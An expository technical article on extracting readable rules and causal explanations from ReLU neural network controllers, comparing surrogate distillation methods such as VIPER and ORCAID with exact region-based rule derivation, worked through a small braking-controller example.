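# Rule extraction and causal explanation for ReLU neural network controllers

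## ReLU controllers and their linear regions

A controller is a function that takes the measured state of a system and returns an action. For a car, the state might be the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is shrinking, and the action might be to brake. Engineers traditionally write controllers by hand, from a model of the system. A learned controller, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is usually a neural network whose weights come from training. Rule extraction is the attempt to restate what a trained network computes as if-then rules that a person can read and check. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), one of the most common designs, the rules can come directly from the weights, because each network's function is made of flat pieces, each with its own linear formula.

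Controllers of this sort can be trained in more than one way. In deep reinforcement learning, a network tries actions in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to favour the actions that earn reward. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a satellite attitude controller that its developers trained this way and then ran in orbit on the nanosatellite InnoCube, alongside the satellite's default proportional-derivative controller. Other designers train a network to copy an existing control method, such as model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every time step over a forecast of how the system will move. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a width and depth that suffice for a ReLU network to approximate that method's output to within a chosen error.

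An operator whose car brakes on an open road will ask why, and a safety assessor will ask the same about situations that have not happened yet. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, distinguish such explanations from formal verification, which proves that a system never produces an unsafe output under stated constraints. They argue that explanations are useful even where such a proof exists, since users may not trust a system on a regulator's guarantee alone. An explanation can reveal an unsafe action, which the user can then report to the designer, or show why a surprising action was safe. They leave testing this argument with real users and regulators, for example in shipping, to future work.

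People who ask why a controller chose an action usually also want to know why it did not choose another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a vehicle took road A, for example, wants to know why it did not take another route. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions, calls what the agent did the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. "Why did the car brake?" and "Why did it not cruise?" therefore need related but separate answers, and giving either one requires knowing where in the state space the controller's choice changes.

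### From neurons to linear regions

A ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to the result. A neuron is on when that sum is positive and off otherwise. The last layer also computes weighted sums, but without a ReLU. In a controller that picks from a list of actions, this layer has one output per action, called the action score, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. Designers often add a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities but keeps their order, so the controller still picks the same action.

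Some controllers output a continuous command instead of choosing an action from a list. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied networks of this kind, with 32 to 192 hidden neurons, that steer simulated walking and swimming bodies. The same description of the hidden layers applies to both kinds of controller.

For any input, write down a 1 for every hidden neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. This list is the activation pattern. It matters because the ReLU is the only part of the network that is not linear, and once the pattern is fixed the ReLUs have nothing left to decide. A neuron that is on passes its weighted sum along unchanged, and a neuron that is off contributes zero. What remains is a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is again a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For a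 network with one hidden layer:

G(x) = W₂ D (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the state, W₁ and b₁ hold the weights and biases of the hidden layer, W₂ and b₂ hold those of the output layer, and D is a square matrix with the activation pattern on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. D is the only part that depends non-linearly on the state. As long as the pattern stays the same, D is constant and G is one linear formula. Deeper networks repeat this step at each layer, and *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (Liu, Cole and colleagues, 2023) gives the full matrices. Mathematicians would call G affine, because of the constant, and keep "linear" for formulas without one, but the literature on these networks mostly uses "linear" for both.

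The inputs that share a pattern form that pattern's linear region. Each neuron supplies one inequality, either that its sum is positive or that its sum is zero or less, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities. The region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove this for ReLU networks of any depth and note that it holds for any other piecewise linear activation function.

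Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six different definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some, like the one above, define regions by activation pattern. Others consider only the function and merge neighbouring patterns that give the same formula, and a merged region need not be convex. The choice of definition can change the count considerably. One of their example networks, with six hidden neurons, has seven activation patterns but only three distinct linear pieces. The pattern-based definition is convenient for extracting rules because a convex region can be written as a list of inequalities joined by "and", which is the form the if-part of a rule needs. Its drawback is that two rules may carry the same formula when one rule would have been enough.

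Cohan and colleagues point out that piecewise-linear control laws are common in hand-built systems, for example in gain scheduling, where a controller switches between linear laws as operating conditions change. A ReLU controller has the same structure, but training determines its switching surfaces, and nobody has written them down.

### The example controller

A controller with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are the gap g to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed v, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and its actions are *brake* and *cruise*. Its weights are small whole numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not learned by training.

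- h1 = ReLU(v − g)
- h2 = ReLU(g − 4)
- h3 = ReLU(v − 6)
- brake score = h1 + 2·h3
- cruise score = h2 + 1

Neuron h1 switches on when the closing speed exceeds the gap, h2 when the gap exceeds 4, and h3 when the closing speed exceeds 6. A high closing speed thus raises the brake score, and a wide gap raises the cruise score.

When the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 7, h1 = 7 − 5 = 2, h2 = 5 − 4 = 1 and h3 = 7 − 6 = 1, so all three neurons are on and the pattern is 111. The brake score is 2 + 2·1 = 4 and the cruise score is 1 + 1 = 2, so the controller brakes. If the gap widens to 8 at the same closing speed, the first neuron switches off because 7 − 8 is negative, while h2 rises to 4 and h3 stays at 1. The pattern is then 011, the brake score is 2 and the cruise score is 5, so the controller cruises.

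Three neurons could produce eight patterns, but only seven occur. The missing one is 001, with h3 on and the other two off. It would need a closing speed above 6, a gap of at most 4, and a closing speed no greater than the gap, which no state satisfies. Liu and colleagues note that, for networks in general, a pattern picked at random may match no input. In the picture, the lines v = g, g = 4 and v = 6 cut the square of possible states into seven pieces, and inside each piece both scores are linear in g and v.

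| Pattern (h1 h2 h3) | Conditions | Brake score | Cruise score | Brakes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | v ≤ g, g ≤ 4, v ≤ 6 | 0 | 1 | never |
| 010 | v ≤ g, g > 4, v ≤ 6 | 0 | g − 3 | never |
| 011 | v ≤ g, g > 4, v > 6 | 2v − 12 | g − 3 | 2v > g + 9 |
| 100 | v > g, g ≤ 4, v ≤ 6 | v − g | 1 | v > g + 1 |
| 101 | v > g, g ≤ 4, v > 6 | 3v − g − 12 | 1 | always |
| 110 | v > g, g > 4, v ≤ 6 | v − g | g − 3 | v > 2g − 3 |
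| 111 | v > g, g > 4, v > 6 | 3v − g − 12 | g − 3 | 3v > 2g + 9 |

The state with gap 5 and closing speed 7 falls in the last row. Its brake score is 3·7 − 5 − 12 = 4 and its cruise score is 5 − 3 = 2, as before. All seven rows have different formulas, so in this network the competing definitions of a linear region give the same count.

The decision boundary is the set of states where the two scores are equal. It crosses four of the seven regions as a chain of straight segments joining these (gap, closing speed) points: (0, 1), (4, 5), (4.5, 6), (9, 9) and (10, 9.5). The controller brakes above the chain and cruises below it. Each gap has exactly one threshold speed, because the cruise score does not depend on v and the brake score never falls as v rises. The designer has to decide separately which action the controller takes on the chain itself.

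Region borders are not the same as the decision boundary. Crossing from one region into another changes the formula but often not the action. For example, if a car has a gap of 3 and its closing speed rises from 5 to 7, the pattern changes from 100 to 101, but the car brakes throughout. The action can also change within a region. At the same gap, the car starts braking once the closing speed passes 4, and the pattern is 100 on both sides of that point.

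The boundary has corners where a hidden neuron switches. At (4, 5) the gap reaches 4 and h2 turns on, at (4.5, 6) the closing speed reaches 6 and h3 turns on, and at (9, 9) the boundary meets the line v = g, where h1 turns off. A first-layer neuron's dividing line is straight, but a deeper neuron's can bend where earlier neurons switch. Suppose the example controller had a second hidden layer with a neuron ReLU(h1 + h3 − 1). Its dividing line would follow v = g + 1 up to (5, 6), where h3 turns on, then climb half as steeply to (7, 7), where h1 turns off, and then run flat at v = 7. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, apart from exceptional weight settings, a deeper neuron's dividing surface is flat inside each region of the layers before it and bends only where it meets an earlier neuron's surface. Because each bend falls on an existing border, the smaller regions that the new surface creates are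 still convex. As *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes, the output layer adds no bends of its own because it has no ReLU.

### Two routes to rules

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before anyone worked out this geometry. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) traces the usual classification of extraction methods to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record its outputs, and fit rules to those pairs without using the network's internals. Decompositional methods use the weights, biases or activations of individual neurons. Eclectic methods, a smaller group, combine the two approaches. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 132 extraction methods and classes nearly half of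 them as pedagogical.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an early pedagogical method that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree to approximate its answers. Applied to the example controller, a method of this kind would collect states labelled *brake* or *cruise* and would have to estimate the chain of segments between them. Reading the weights gives those segments exactly. The fourth row of the table, for example, amounts to a rule: if v > g, g ≤ 4, v ≤ 6 and v > g + 1, then brake. Rules like this, whose conditions compare one input with another, are called oblique. Most of the methods in the survey by Ciatto and colleagues produce conditions that compare a single input with a fixed number, such as "v > 6". Those are easier to read, but no finite set of them can reproduce a slanted boundary exactly.

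Pedagogical methods work on any network architecture, and Hailesilassie judges them less computationally demanding than decompositional methods, which go through the network layer by layer. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks, because the search for rules grows exponentially with the number of input attributes. This limit applies to methods that search for a description of the whole network. Finding the single region around a given state needs no such search, since one pass through the network yields the activation pattern.

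Methods that look inside the network can still produce approximate rules. DeepRED, a decompositional method that Hailesilassie describes, uses decision trees to express each layer in terms of the one before and then merges the results, so its rules are only as accurate as the trees. *REALM* (2026) starts from the activation patterns of a ReLU network but finds the exact division of the input space too fine to interpret. It therefore groups the regions into a few larger ones and fits a simple model to each, which makes the result approximate. Keeping each region's own inequalities and formula makes the rules exact, but requires a rule for every region.

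Woods and colleagues choose the decompositional approach for this reason. They write that most explanation methods work on a distilled version of the controller, a simpler model trained to imitate it. They object that this copy performs significantly worse than the original and is not guaranteed to reflect how the original reaches its decisions. The loss in performance will vary from one controller to the next and has to be measured. The missing guarantee is harder to fix, because agreement on the queried states leaves all the other states unchecked.

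## Rules taken from a distilled copy of the controller

Distillation applies the pedagogical approach to a controller by training a copy of it, called a surrogate, which is usually a decision tree or a short set of rules. In most methods, a developer runs the controller in a simulator and records each state it reaches and the action it outputs there. A learning algorithm then fits a tree or rule set to these pairs, treating the controller's actions as the correct answers. To explain an action, the developer looks up the rule that covers the current state and shows the user its conditions.

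A copy trained only on states that the controller visits can fail when it controls the system itself, because a small mistake can lead to states that its training data don't cover. DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011, deals with this by letting the copy control the system during training. It records the action that the original controller would have taken in each state the copy reaches, adds these state-action pairs to the existing data, and fits the copy again.

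Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on DAgger to produce VIPER, which later work still uses as a baseline. Their addition concerns which states the tree should get right. In many states a wrong action costs little, while in a few it ends the task. VIPER therefore gives each recorded state s a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

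Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the original network afterward, and the minimum runs over all available actions. V(s) is the expected total reward if the network also chooses the first action. The weight is thus the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. It would be larger when a car is closing fast on an obstacle than when the road is empty.

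VIPER collects episodes driven by the network in its first round and by the latest tree in later rounds. After each round it draws a training set from all the states collected so far, favouring those with large weights, and fits a new tree. It then keeps the best tree of all the rounds. On the video game Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers, 80 rounds of ten episodes produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Even VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

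### Reading answers from a tree

Every path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is an if-then rule. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) uses these rules to answer questions in PolicyExplainer, a visual tool for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. When a user asks why the agent took an action, the tool follows the current state down the tree and shows the conditions on its path, merging repeated tests of one feature into a single range. When a user asks why the agent did not take some other action, the tool finds the nearest state in which the agent would take it and shows the rules for both states side by side. To explain when the agent takes an action, the tool shows the rules for the three leaves with that action that cover the most states.

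In one of their demonstrations, a warehouse robot can hold two boxes but has learned to carry only one at a time. A user who sees it pass a second box without stopping can ask when it picks boxes up. The displayed rule shows that it does so only when it is holding nothing, which explains why it passed the second box.

Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfit each tree to the complete list of states and report that it matches the policy on at least 99% of states in every domain. Overfitting is harmless here because the tree is trained on every state. That isn't possible for a controller with continuous inputs, which has infinitely many states. For such controllers, PolicyExplainer first selects the states it rates as most important, so the states in between go unchecked.

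A large tree is also much less useful as an explanation. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that one can always compute which rules in a VIPER tree led to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) does not imitate the policy in this way and instead explains actions using a causal model that links them to rewards.

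### Copies with a formula in each region

Ordinary decision trees suit controllers that choose from a list of actions. If the output is a continuous command, such as a force, a tree with one fixed value per leaf needs many leaves to approximate a gradual change. Two recent methods instead use a linear formula in each region of the copy. This makes the copy piecewise linear, like the ReLU network, but with far fewer regions, whose borders are determined by the training data.

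Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, divide the state space into Voronoi cells, each containing the states closer to its centre than to any other. The algorithm starts with a single cell, runs the network, and trains a linear formula for each cell on the visited states inside it. If a formula's average error along a trajectory passes a threshold, the state where this happens becomes the centre of a new cell, provided it is far enough from the old centre. Neighbouring cells with nearly identical formulas merge. The formulas are short, but Deproost and colleagues concede that the cells are hard to interpret, because each one's shape depends on the positions of the surrounding centres.

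*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) writes the regions as explicit conditions. The method runs the network, clusters the visited states, and samples new states around the cluster centres so that frequently visited states do not dominate. It then grows a tree with oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. To choose a split, it tries many random ones, fits a linear formula on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest error. If that error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the split. The method then drops inputs that contribute little, merges adjacent regions that one formula can serve, and repeats the process in a DAgger loop.

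ORCAID reduced a network with four hidden layers and 960 ReLU neurons in total to two rules. The network controlled the car in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. In one region the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, and everywhere else it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity, both rescaled.

### Fidelity and task performance

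Fidelity measures how closely a copy follows the original controller. For a controller that picks from a list of actions, fidelity is the share of states, under a specified distribution, on which both choose the same action. Continuous commands almost never match exactly, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the mean squared difference between the two outputs. Task performance is separate from fidelity and is the reward the copy earns when it controls the system itself.

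How often a copy agrees with the original policy doesn't determine how much reward it earns. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a constructed task that lasts T steps. The original policy moves left along a row of states, turns down at one particular state, and collects a reward of T. A copy that always moves left disagrees with it on only one of the T steps, but misses the turn and earns nothing. A copy that always moves right disagrees on almost every step, but reaches another reward nearly as large.

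On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared an ordinary decision tree with RuleFit, an older rule-learning method, as copies of a neural network controller. The tree's commands were closer to the network's, with a mean squared error of 0.056 against 0.077, but the tree earned only 17% of the network's reward, while RuleFit earned 85%. Small deviations can compound from one step to the next, and the average error doesn't show whether they occur in states where they affect the robot's balance. A high reward only shows that a copy is good at the task, so a developer who wants to know how well it explains the controller should look at its fidelity to the network.

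### A one-split copy of the example controller

The braking controller from the first section is simple enough that we can compute fidelity exactly. The smallest possible tree has a single split, and ours brakes if v is above 6 and otherwise cruises. We assume that gap and closing speed each range from 0 to 10, with every combination equally likely.

The copy makes mistakes on both sides of its threshold. At short gaps, the controller brakes at some speeds below the threshold, so the copy wrongly cruises on 12.25% of the square. At wide gaps, the controller cruises at some speeds above it, so the copy wrongly brakes on another 10%. The two agree on the remaining 77.75%. More training data would hardly help, because the best possible threshold on closing speed, 6⅓, raises agreement only to 77.9%. A copy that never braked would still agree with the controller on 57.75% of the square.

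These percentages depend on which states are included. If the gap is always at least 5 and the closing speed never exceeds 6, both the copy and the controller always cruise, and fidelity is 100%. If the gap is at most 4 and the closing speed at most 6, fidelity drops to 50%. A developer who recorded data on open roads could report a perfect copy, while a user in dense traffic would get wrong answers half the time. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the states it was measured on. For explanations, the relevant states are the ones users will ask about, which may well be rare or surprising and make up only a small part of the recorded data.

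Even if the copy has high average agreement with the controller, its answer for any single state may be wrong. With a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 5, the copy's rule gives *cruise*, because the closing speed is not above 6. The controller brakes in that state, because its brake score is 4 and its cruise score is 1. A user who relied on the copy would wrongly expect the car to cruise towards an obstacle directly ahead.

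An explanation system could catch this error by also running the controller and withholding the answer whenever the controller and the copy disagree. This check takes almost no extra computation, but it compares only the actions. At the same gap and a closing speed of 7, both brake, so the check accepts the copy's explanation that the car brakes because its closing speed is above 6. The controller would keep braking at that gap until the closing speed fell to 2, but a user would infer from the explanation that it would not brake at 5. The copy also has no condition on the gap, although at a closing speed of 5, whether the controller brakes depends only on the gap.

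A larger tree would reduce these errors, but some states near the boundary would always get the wrong answer because no finite set of single-input thresholds can reproduce a slanted boundary exactly (see the first section). Oblique splits like ORCAID's could in principle match the example controller's boundary, which has only four straight segments. However, the fitting process is not guaranteed to find those splits, and a developer who only queries the controller cannot confirm that it has.

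### Do copies perform worse?

Woods and colleagues write in their abstract, without giving an experiment or citation, that a distilled policy "necessarily degrades in performance significantly" compared with the original. The published results are mixed. The table shows mean returns reported by Bastani and colleagues for VIPER, Deproost and colleagues for Voronoi cells, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues for ORCAID. For ORCAID, the copy's reward is a percentage of the network's, and size is the number of non-zero coefficients and conditions in the rules.

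| Method | Task | Size of copy | Network | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Pong | 769 nodes | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| VIPER | Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| VIPER | Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Voronoi cells | SimpleGoal | 13 cells (best copy) | 16.6 | 12.7 |
| Voronoi cells | Mountain Car | 32 cells (best copy) | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| ORCAID | Mountain Car | 24 | 100% | 98% |
| ORCAID | Inverted double pendulum | 146 | 100% | 103% |
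| ORCAID | Lunar Lander | 316 | 100% | 90% |
| ORCAID | Half-cheetah | 3,215 | 100% | 78% |

Several copies match the original's score, so a distilled copy does not necessarily perform worse. Some of these matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because different policies can reach the task's maximum score. In cart-pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, a tree with a single split reaches the maximum because the pole only has to stay above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues note that neither this kind of tree nor the network is stable in the engineering sense, which requires the system to settle at its target.

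The word "significantly" is fair for some of the other tasks. In SimpleGoal, an agent must cross a square while avoiding a pit in the middle, and the average return of 85 Voronoi copies fell by nearly four points. Deproost and colleagues suggest that the copies need more cells, or more complex formulas, around the pit. The training data may also contribute, since their algorithm learns only from episodes controlled by the network, and a network that avoids the pit visits few states beside it. An earlier paper, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), states more generally that a tree that approximates the expert poorly also performs poorly.

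How much reward a copy loses depends largely on its maximum size. On Lunar Lander, ORCAID's smallest model had a size of 27 and earned 38% of the network's reward. At a size of 141 it earned 72%, at 316 it earned 90%, and doubling the size again added only two percentage points. A very short copy can perform about as well as the network on Mountain Car, but not on Lunar Lander.

Woods and colleagues also object that a copy may not reflect how the original decides, and this half of their objection holds up better. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree with 31 nodes on a simplified version of Pong, and it scored perfectly over 50 games, as the network did. They then checked the tree formally and found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which its paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, although they could not rule out that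 it failed elsewhere. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network could fail from that position.

### The case for surrogates

Despite these problems, a surrogate's rules can be short, and the developer decides how short. A person can keep two rules for Mountain Car in mind, whereas an exact description of the same network needs a rule for every region. There is still little evidence that people find such copies easier to understand. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models grade the clarity of their rules and left human judges to future work. Mishra and colleagues tested PolicyExplainer on people, including ten graduate students, and report that it promoted trust and understanding better than text explanations did. However, their study compared two ways of presenting a policy and did not include exact rules.

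Distillation, like other pedagogical methods, also works on any architecture, whereas the geometric method that Woods and colleagues propose works only on networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. They leave other designs, such as the convolutional networks common in image processing, to later work. A company that buys a controller without access to its weights can still distil it if the company can run the controller on states of its choosing.

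Fidelity can be estimated to any desired precision by comparing the two models on enough states. If 3,000 states drawn independently from some distribution produce no disagreement, then fidelity under that distribution is at least 99.9%, with 95% confidence. This is useful to someone who wants a general picture of the controller's behaviour, but much less useful to someone investigating one accident, who needs to know whether the rule is true in that state and the states around it.

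An inaccurate copy can also be useful for testing. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from copies of a simulated swimming robot's controller, reflected the rules' conditions, and let the reflected rules override the network in the mirror-image situations. In some runs the robot earned more reward, which suggested that the network had not fully learned the symmetry of the robot's body. Some of the copies divided the state space into only two parts, but their inaccuracy did not matter because the test measured the reward of the actual network with the override in place.

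Finally, a developer can discard the network and use the copy as the controller. VIPER was originally designed for this purpose, to produce policies that are easier to verify. For its Pong tree, computing how far a state could shift before the action changed took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a verification tool for ReLU networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states with a neural network for the game, and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Once the tree is the controller, its rules describe exactly what the system computes, so fidelity to the old network no longer matters. The developer then has to accept any loss of performance and any new faults, such as the missed ball in simplified Pong.

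## Deriving an exact rule from one linear region

When the network itself stays in control, a developer can derive a rule for any particular state from the weights, without training a copy. The rule consists of a list of linear inequalities and an action. It is exact, meaning that the network chooses this action in every state that satisfies the inequalities, including untested states.

### From a state to a list of inequalities

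The developer first runs the network on the state and records the activation pattern. In the example controller, suppose the gap is 9 and the closing speed is 4. The three hidden sums are 4 − 9 = −5, 9 − 4 = 5 and 4 − 6 = −2, so only h2 is on and the pattern is 010. The brake score is 0 and the cruise score is 6, so the controller cruises.

With the pattern fixed, the first section's formula for one hidden layer extends to any depth. Let W₁ to W_L hold the weights of the L hidden layers and b₁ to b_L their biases, and let the index L + 1 stand for the output layer. Dⱼ is the diagonal matrix that carries layer j's part of the pattern. Liu and colleagues build the formulas one layer at a time:

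Ŵ₁ = W₁ and b̂₁ = b₁

Ŵⱼ = Wⱼ Dⱼ₋₁ Ŵⱼ₋₁ and b̂ⱼ = Wⱼ Dⱼ₋₁ b̂ⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ, for j = 2, …, L + 1

The expression Ŵⱼx + b̂ⱼ gives the sums in layer j, before any ReLU is applied to them, in terms of the state x. Multiplying by Dⱼ₋₁ zeroes the previous layer's inactive neurons. For j = L + 1, the expression gives the action scores. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) instead deletes the rows and columns that belong to inactive neurons, which avoids multiplying by zeros.

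With the inputs in the order (g, v), the example controller has these matrices, where a semicolon separates rows:

W₁ = [−1 1; 1 0; 0 1], b₁ = (0, −4, −6)

W₂ = [1 0 2; 0 1 0], b₂ = (0, 1)

For the pattern 010, D₁ has a single 1 in the middle of its diagonal, so W₂D₁W₁ is [0 0; 1 0] and W₂D₁b₁ + b₂ is (0, −3). Throughout the region, the brake score is therefore 0 and the cruise score is g − 3, which equals 6 at a gap of 9, as before.

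The same formulas give the region's inequalities, one per hidden neuron. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, point out that we can relax the condition for a neuron that is on from "positive" to "zero or positive", because a ReLU outputs zero at the border whether we call the neuron on or off. The region then includes its borders. For the example state, the three inequalities are v ≤ g, g ≥ 4 and v ≤ 6.

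In a deeper network, a neuron's inequality depends on the pattern of the layers before it, which is why the dividing line of ReLU(h1 + h3 − 1) in the first section bends. Where h1 and h3 are both on, that neuron is on when 2v > g + 7. Where both are off, as at the example state, its sum is −1 whatever the gap and speed, so the condition −1 ≤ 0 is always true and the rule can omit it.

A state exactly on a border can have an activation pattern whose region has no width. For example, if a network had the neurons ReLU(v − g) and ReLU(g − v), both would be off only when v = g, so the region for that pattern would be a line. Vincent and Schwager avoid this by starting from a point in the interior of a region.

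### Adding the conditions for the action

Because the action can change within a region, the rule also needs one inequality for each of the other actions. The chosen action's score must be higher than the other action's score. A controller with four actions, for example, needs three such inequalities.

Woods and colleagues write these inequalities with an output function σ applied to the scores:

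σ(score of the chosen action) > σ(score of the rival)

In most controllers σ is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. In that form the inequality is not linear in the state, and a linear program cannot handle it. However, the softmax keeps the scores in order, because both sides have the same positive denominator and the exponential function always increases. We can therefore drop it and compare the scores themselves:

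(ŵ_c − ŵ_r)·x + (b̂_c − b̂_r) > 0

Here ŵ_c and ŵ_r are the rows of the output matrix Ŵ for the chosen and the rival action, and b̂_c and b̂_r are their constants. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) applies the same reasoning to classifiers. Its closed-form expression for the network applies a softmax to linear scores, and those scores define the decision boundary.

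Woods and colleagues allow σ to be "an arbitrary activation function" other than ReLU, which is too broad. The simplification works for any function that preserves the order of the scores, such as a sigmoid applied to each one, but fails for one that reverses or merges scores, such as the absolute value. Some controllers sample their action from the softmax probabilities. For these, the rule gives the most probable action, but the controller will sometimes take another.

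In the example, *brake* is the only alternative to *cruise*, and the cruise score g − 3 must exceed 0. The full conditions are therefore v ≤ g, g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 and g > 3.

### Removing redundant conditions

The condition g > 3 is redundant because every gap of at least 4 is above 3. This is easy to see with two inputs, but a network with a hundred hidden neurons gives more than a hundred conditions, each involving every input. Linear programs can find the redundant ones. To test a condition written as a·x ≤ c, the algorithm sets it aside and maximises a·x subject to all the others. If the maximum is at most c, the other conditions imply this one, and the algorithm deletes it. If the maximum is greater than c or does not exist, the algorithm keeps the condition.

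The table applies the test to the four conditions in order, given that gap and closing speed both lie between 0 and 10.

| Condition | Most extreme value the others allow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| g > 3 | lowest gap: 4 | redundant |
| g ≥ 4 | lowest gap: 0 | keep |
| v ≤ 6 | highest closing speed: 10 | keep |
| v ≤ g | largest v − g: 2, at gap 4 and speed 6 | keep |

The remaining conditions form the rule "if g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 and v ≤ g, then cruise". The rule can omit the limits of 0 and 10 because they hold for every state the controller can receive. Including them in the linear programs still helps, since they can make further conditions redundant.

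The action inequalities are strict, so the test for them changes slightly. The algorithm should delete an action condition only when the maximum is strictly below the limit. If the maximum equals the limit, deleting the condition could make the rule cover inputs where two actions tie.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent test for the region's inequalities. It reverses one inequality and checks whether any state satisfies the new list. If no state does, the original inequality is redundant. Otherwise, the inequality marks a border with a neighbouring region, which is useful for exploring the rest of the network. In one example, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, only four of the 20 lines bound the region examined, so a rule for that region needs four region conditions instead of 20.

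The algorithm must remove duplicate conditions before these tests begin. Suppose the designer of the example controller had replaced the term 2·h3 in the brake score with two identical neurons, each computing ReLU(v − 6) and each with weight 1. The controller would behave exactly as before, but the list would contain v ≤ 6 twice. When the algorithm tests either copy against the other conditions in the full list, the remaining copy implies it, so both look redundant. Deleting both leaves the rule "if g ≥ 4 and v ≤ g, then cruise", which is false because at a gap of 10 and a closing speed of 10, the brake score is 8 and the cruise score is 7.

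Vincent and Schwager call it critical to remove duplicates first. They scale each inequality so that its coefficient vector has length 1, which makes v ≤ 6 and 2v ≤ 12 identical, and then find duplicates by direct comparison. They report that many of the conditions in the regions they computed were duplicates or redundant. Deleting conditions one at a time, and testing each against only those still on the list, also prevents both copies of a condition from being deleted, because the first is gone by the time the second is tested. After duplicates are removed, the order of the tests doesn't matter for a region of full dimension because, as Liu and colleagues note, such a region has a unique smallest set of inequalities.

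### The "why" algorithm

Woods and colleagues combine these steps into an algorithm that answers the question "why this action?". They presented it at a conference in York in June 2025 and posted the paper as a preprint in May 2026. Given a network and a state, the algorithm runs the network, records the pattern, writes out the region's inequalities and adds those for the rival actions. It then solves one linear program per condition and returns the conditions that remain as a "minimally complete explanation". A later section discusses whether such a list is minimal as an explanation, and not only as a description of a region.

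The algorithm has no step for handling duplicates. The paper describes the removal as iterative, which would be safe, but it also recommends solving the linear programs in parallel because they are independent. They are independent only if each uses the full original list, and then both copies of a duplicate are removed. A parallel implementation should therefore remove duplicates first, as Vincent and Schwager do.

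Most parts of the method used by Woods and colleagues come from earlier work. The matrices and the redundancy test come from Liu and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues published an exact method of this kind, called OpenBox, in 2018. OpenBox computes the linear formula and the region for a given input and removes the region's redundant inequalities. It then explains the decision by the coefficients of the score formulas and, separately, by the coefficients of the region's borders. Woods and colleagues instead combine the conditions for the region and the winning action into one if-then rule, and they apply the method to controllers.

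Their paper reports no experiments, and they describe their discussion as purely theoretical. They published code but give no rule lengths or running times for any trained controller. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Chu and colleagues' tests of OpenBox. They trained small networks, with 784 pixel inputs and ten hidden neurons, to distinguish two kinds of clothing item, such as ankle boots and bags. On 600 test images per task, they compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's exactly on every image, while LIME's differed slightly on the easier task and greatly on the harder one.

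The perfect match follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the implementation was correct. A more informative result is that about half of the images lay in the same region as the most similar other image, so both received exactly the same OpenBox explanation. For the rest, the two explanations could differ. Neither result shows how long the rules would be for a controller with a hundred neurons.

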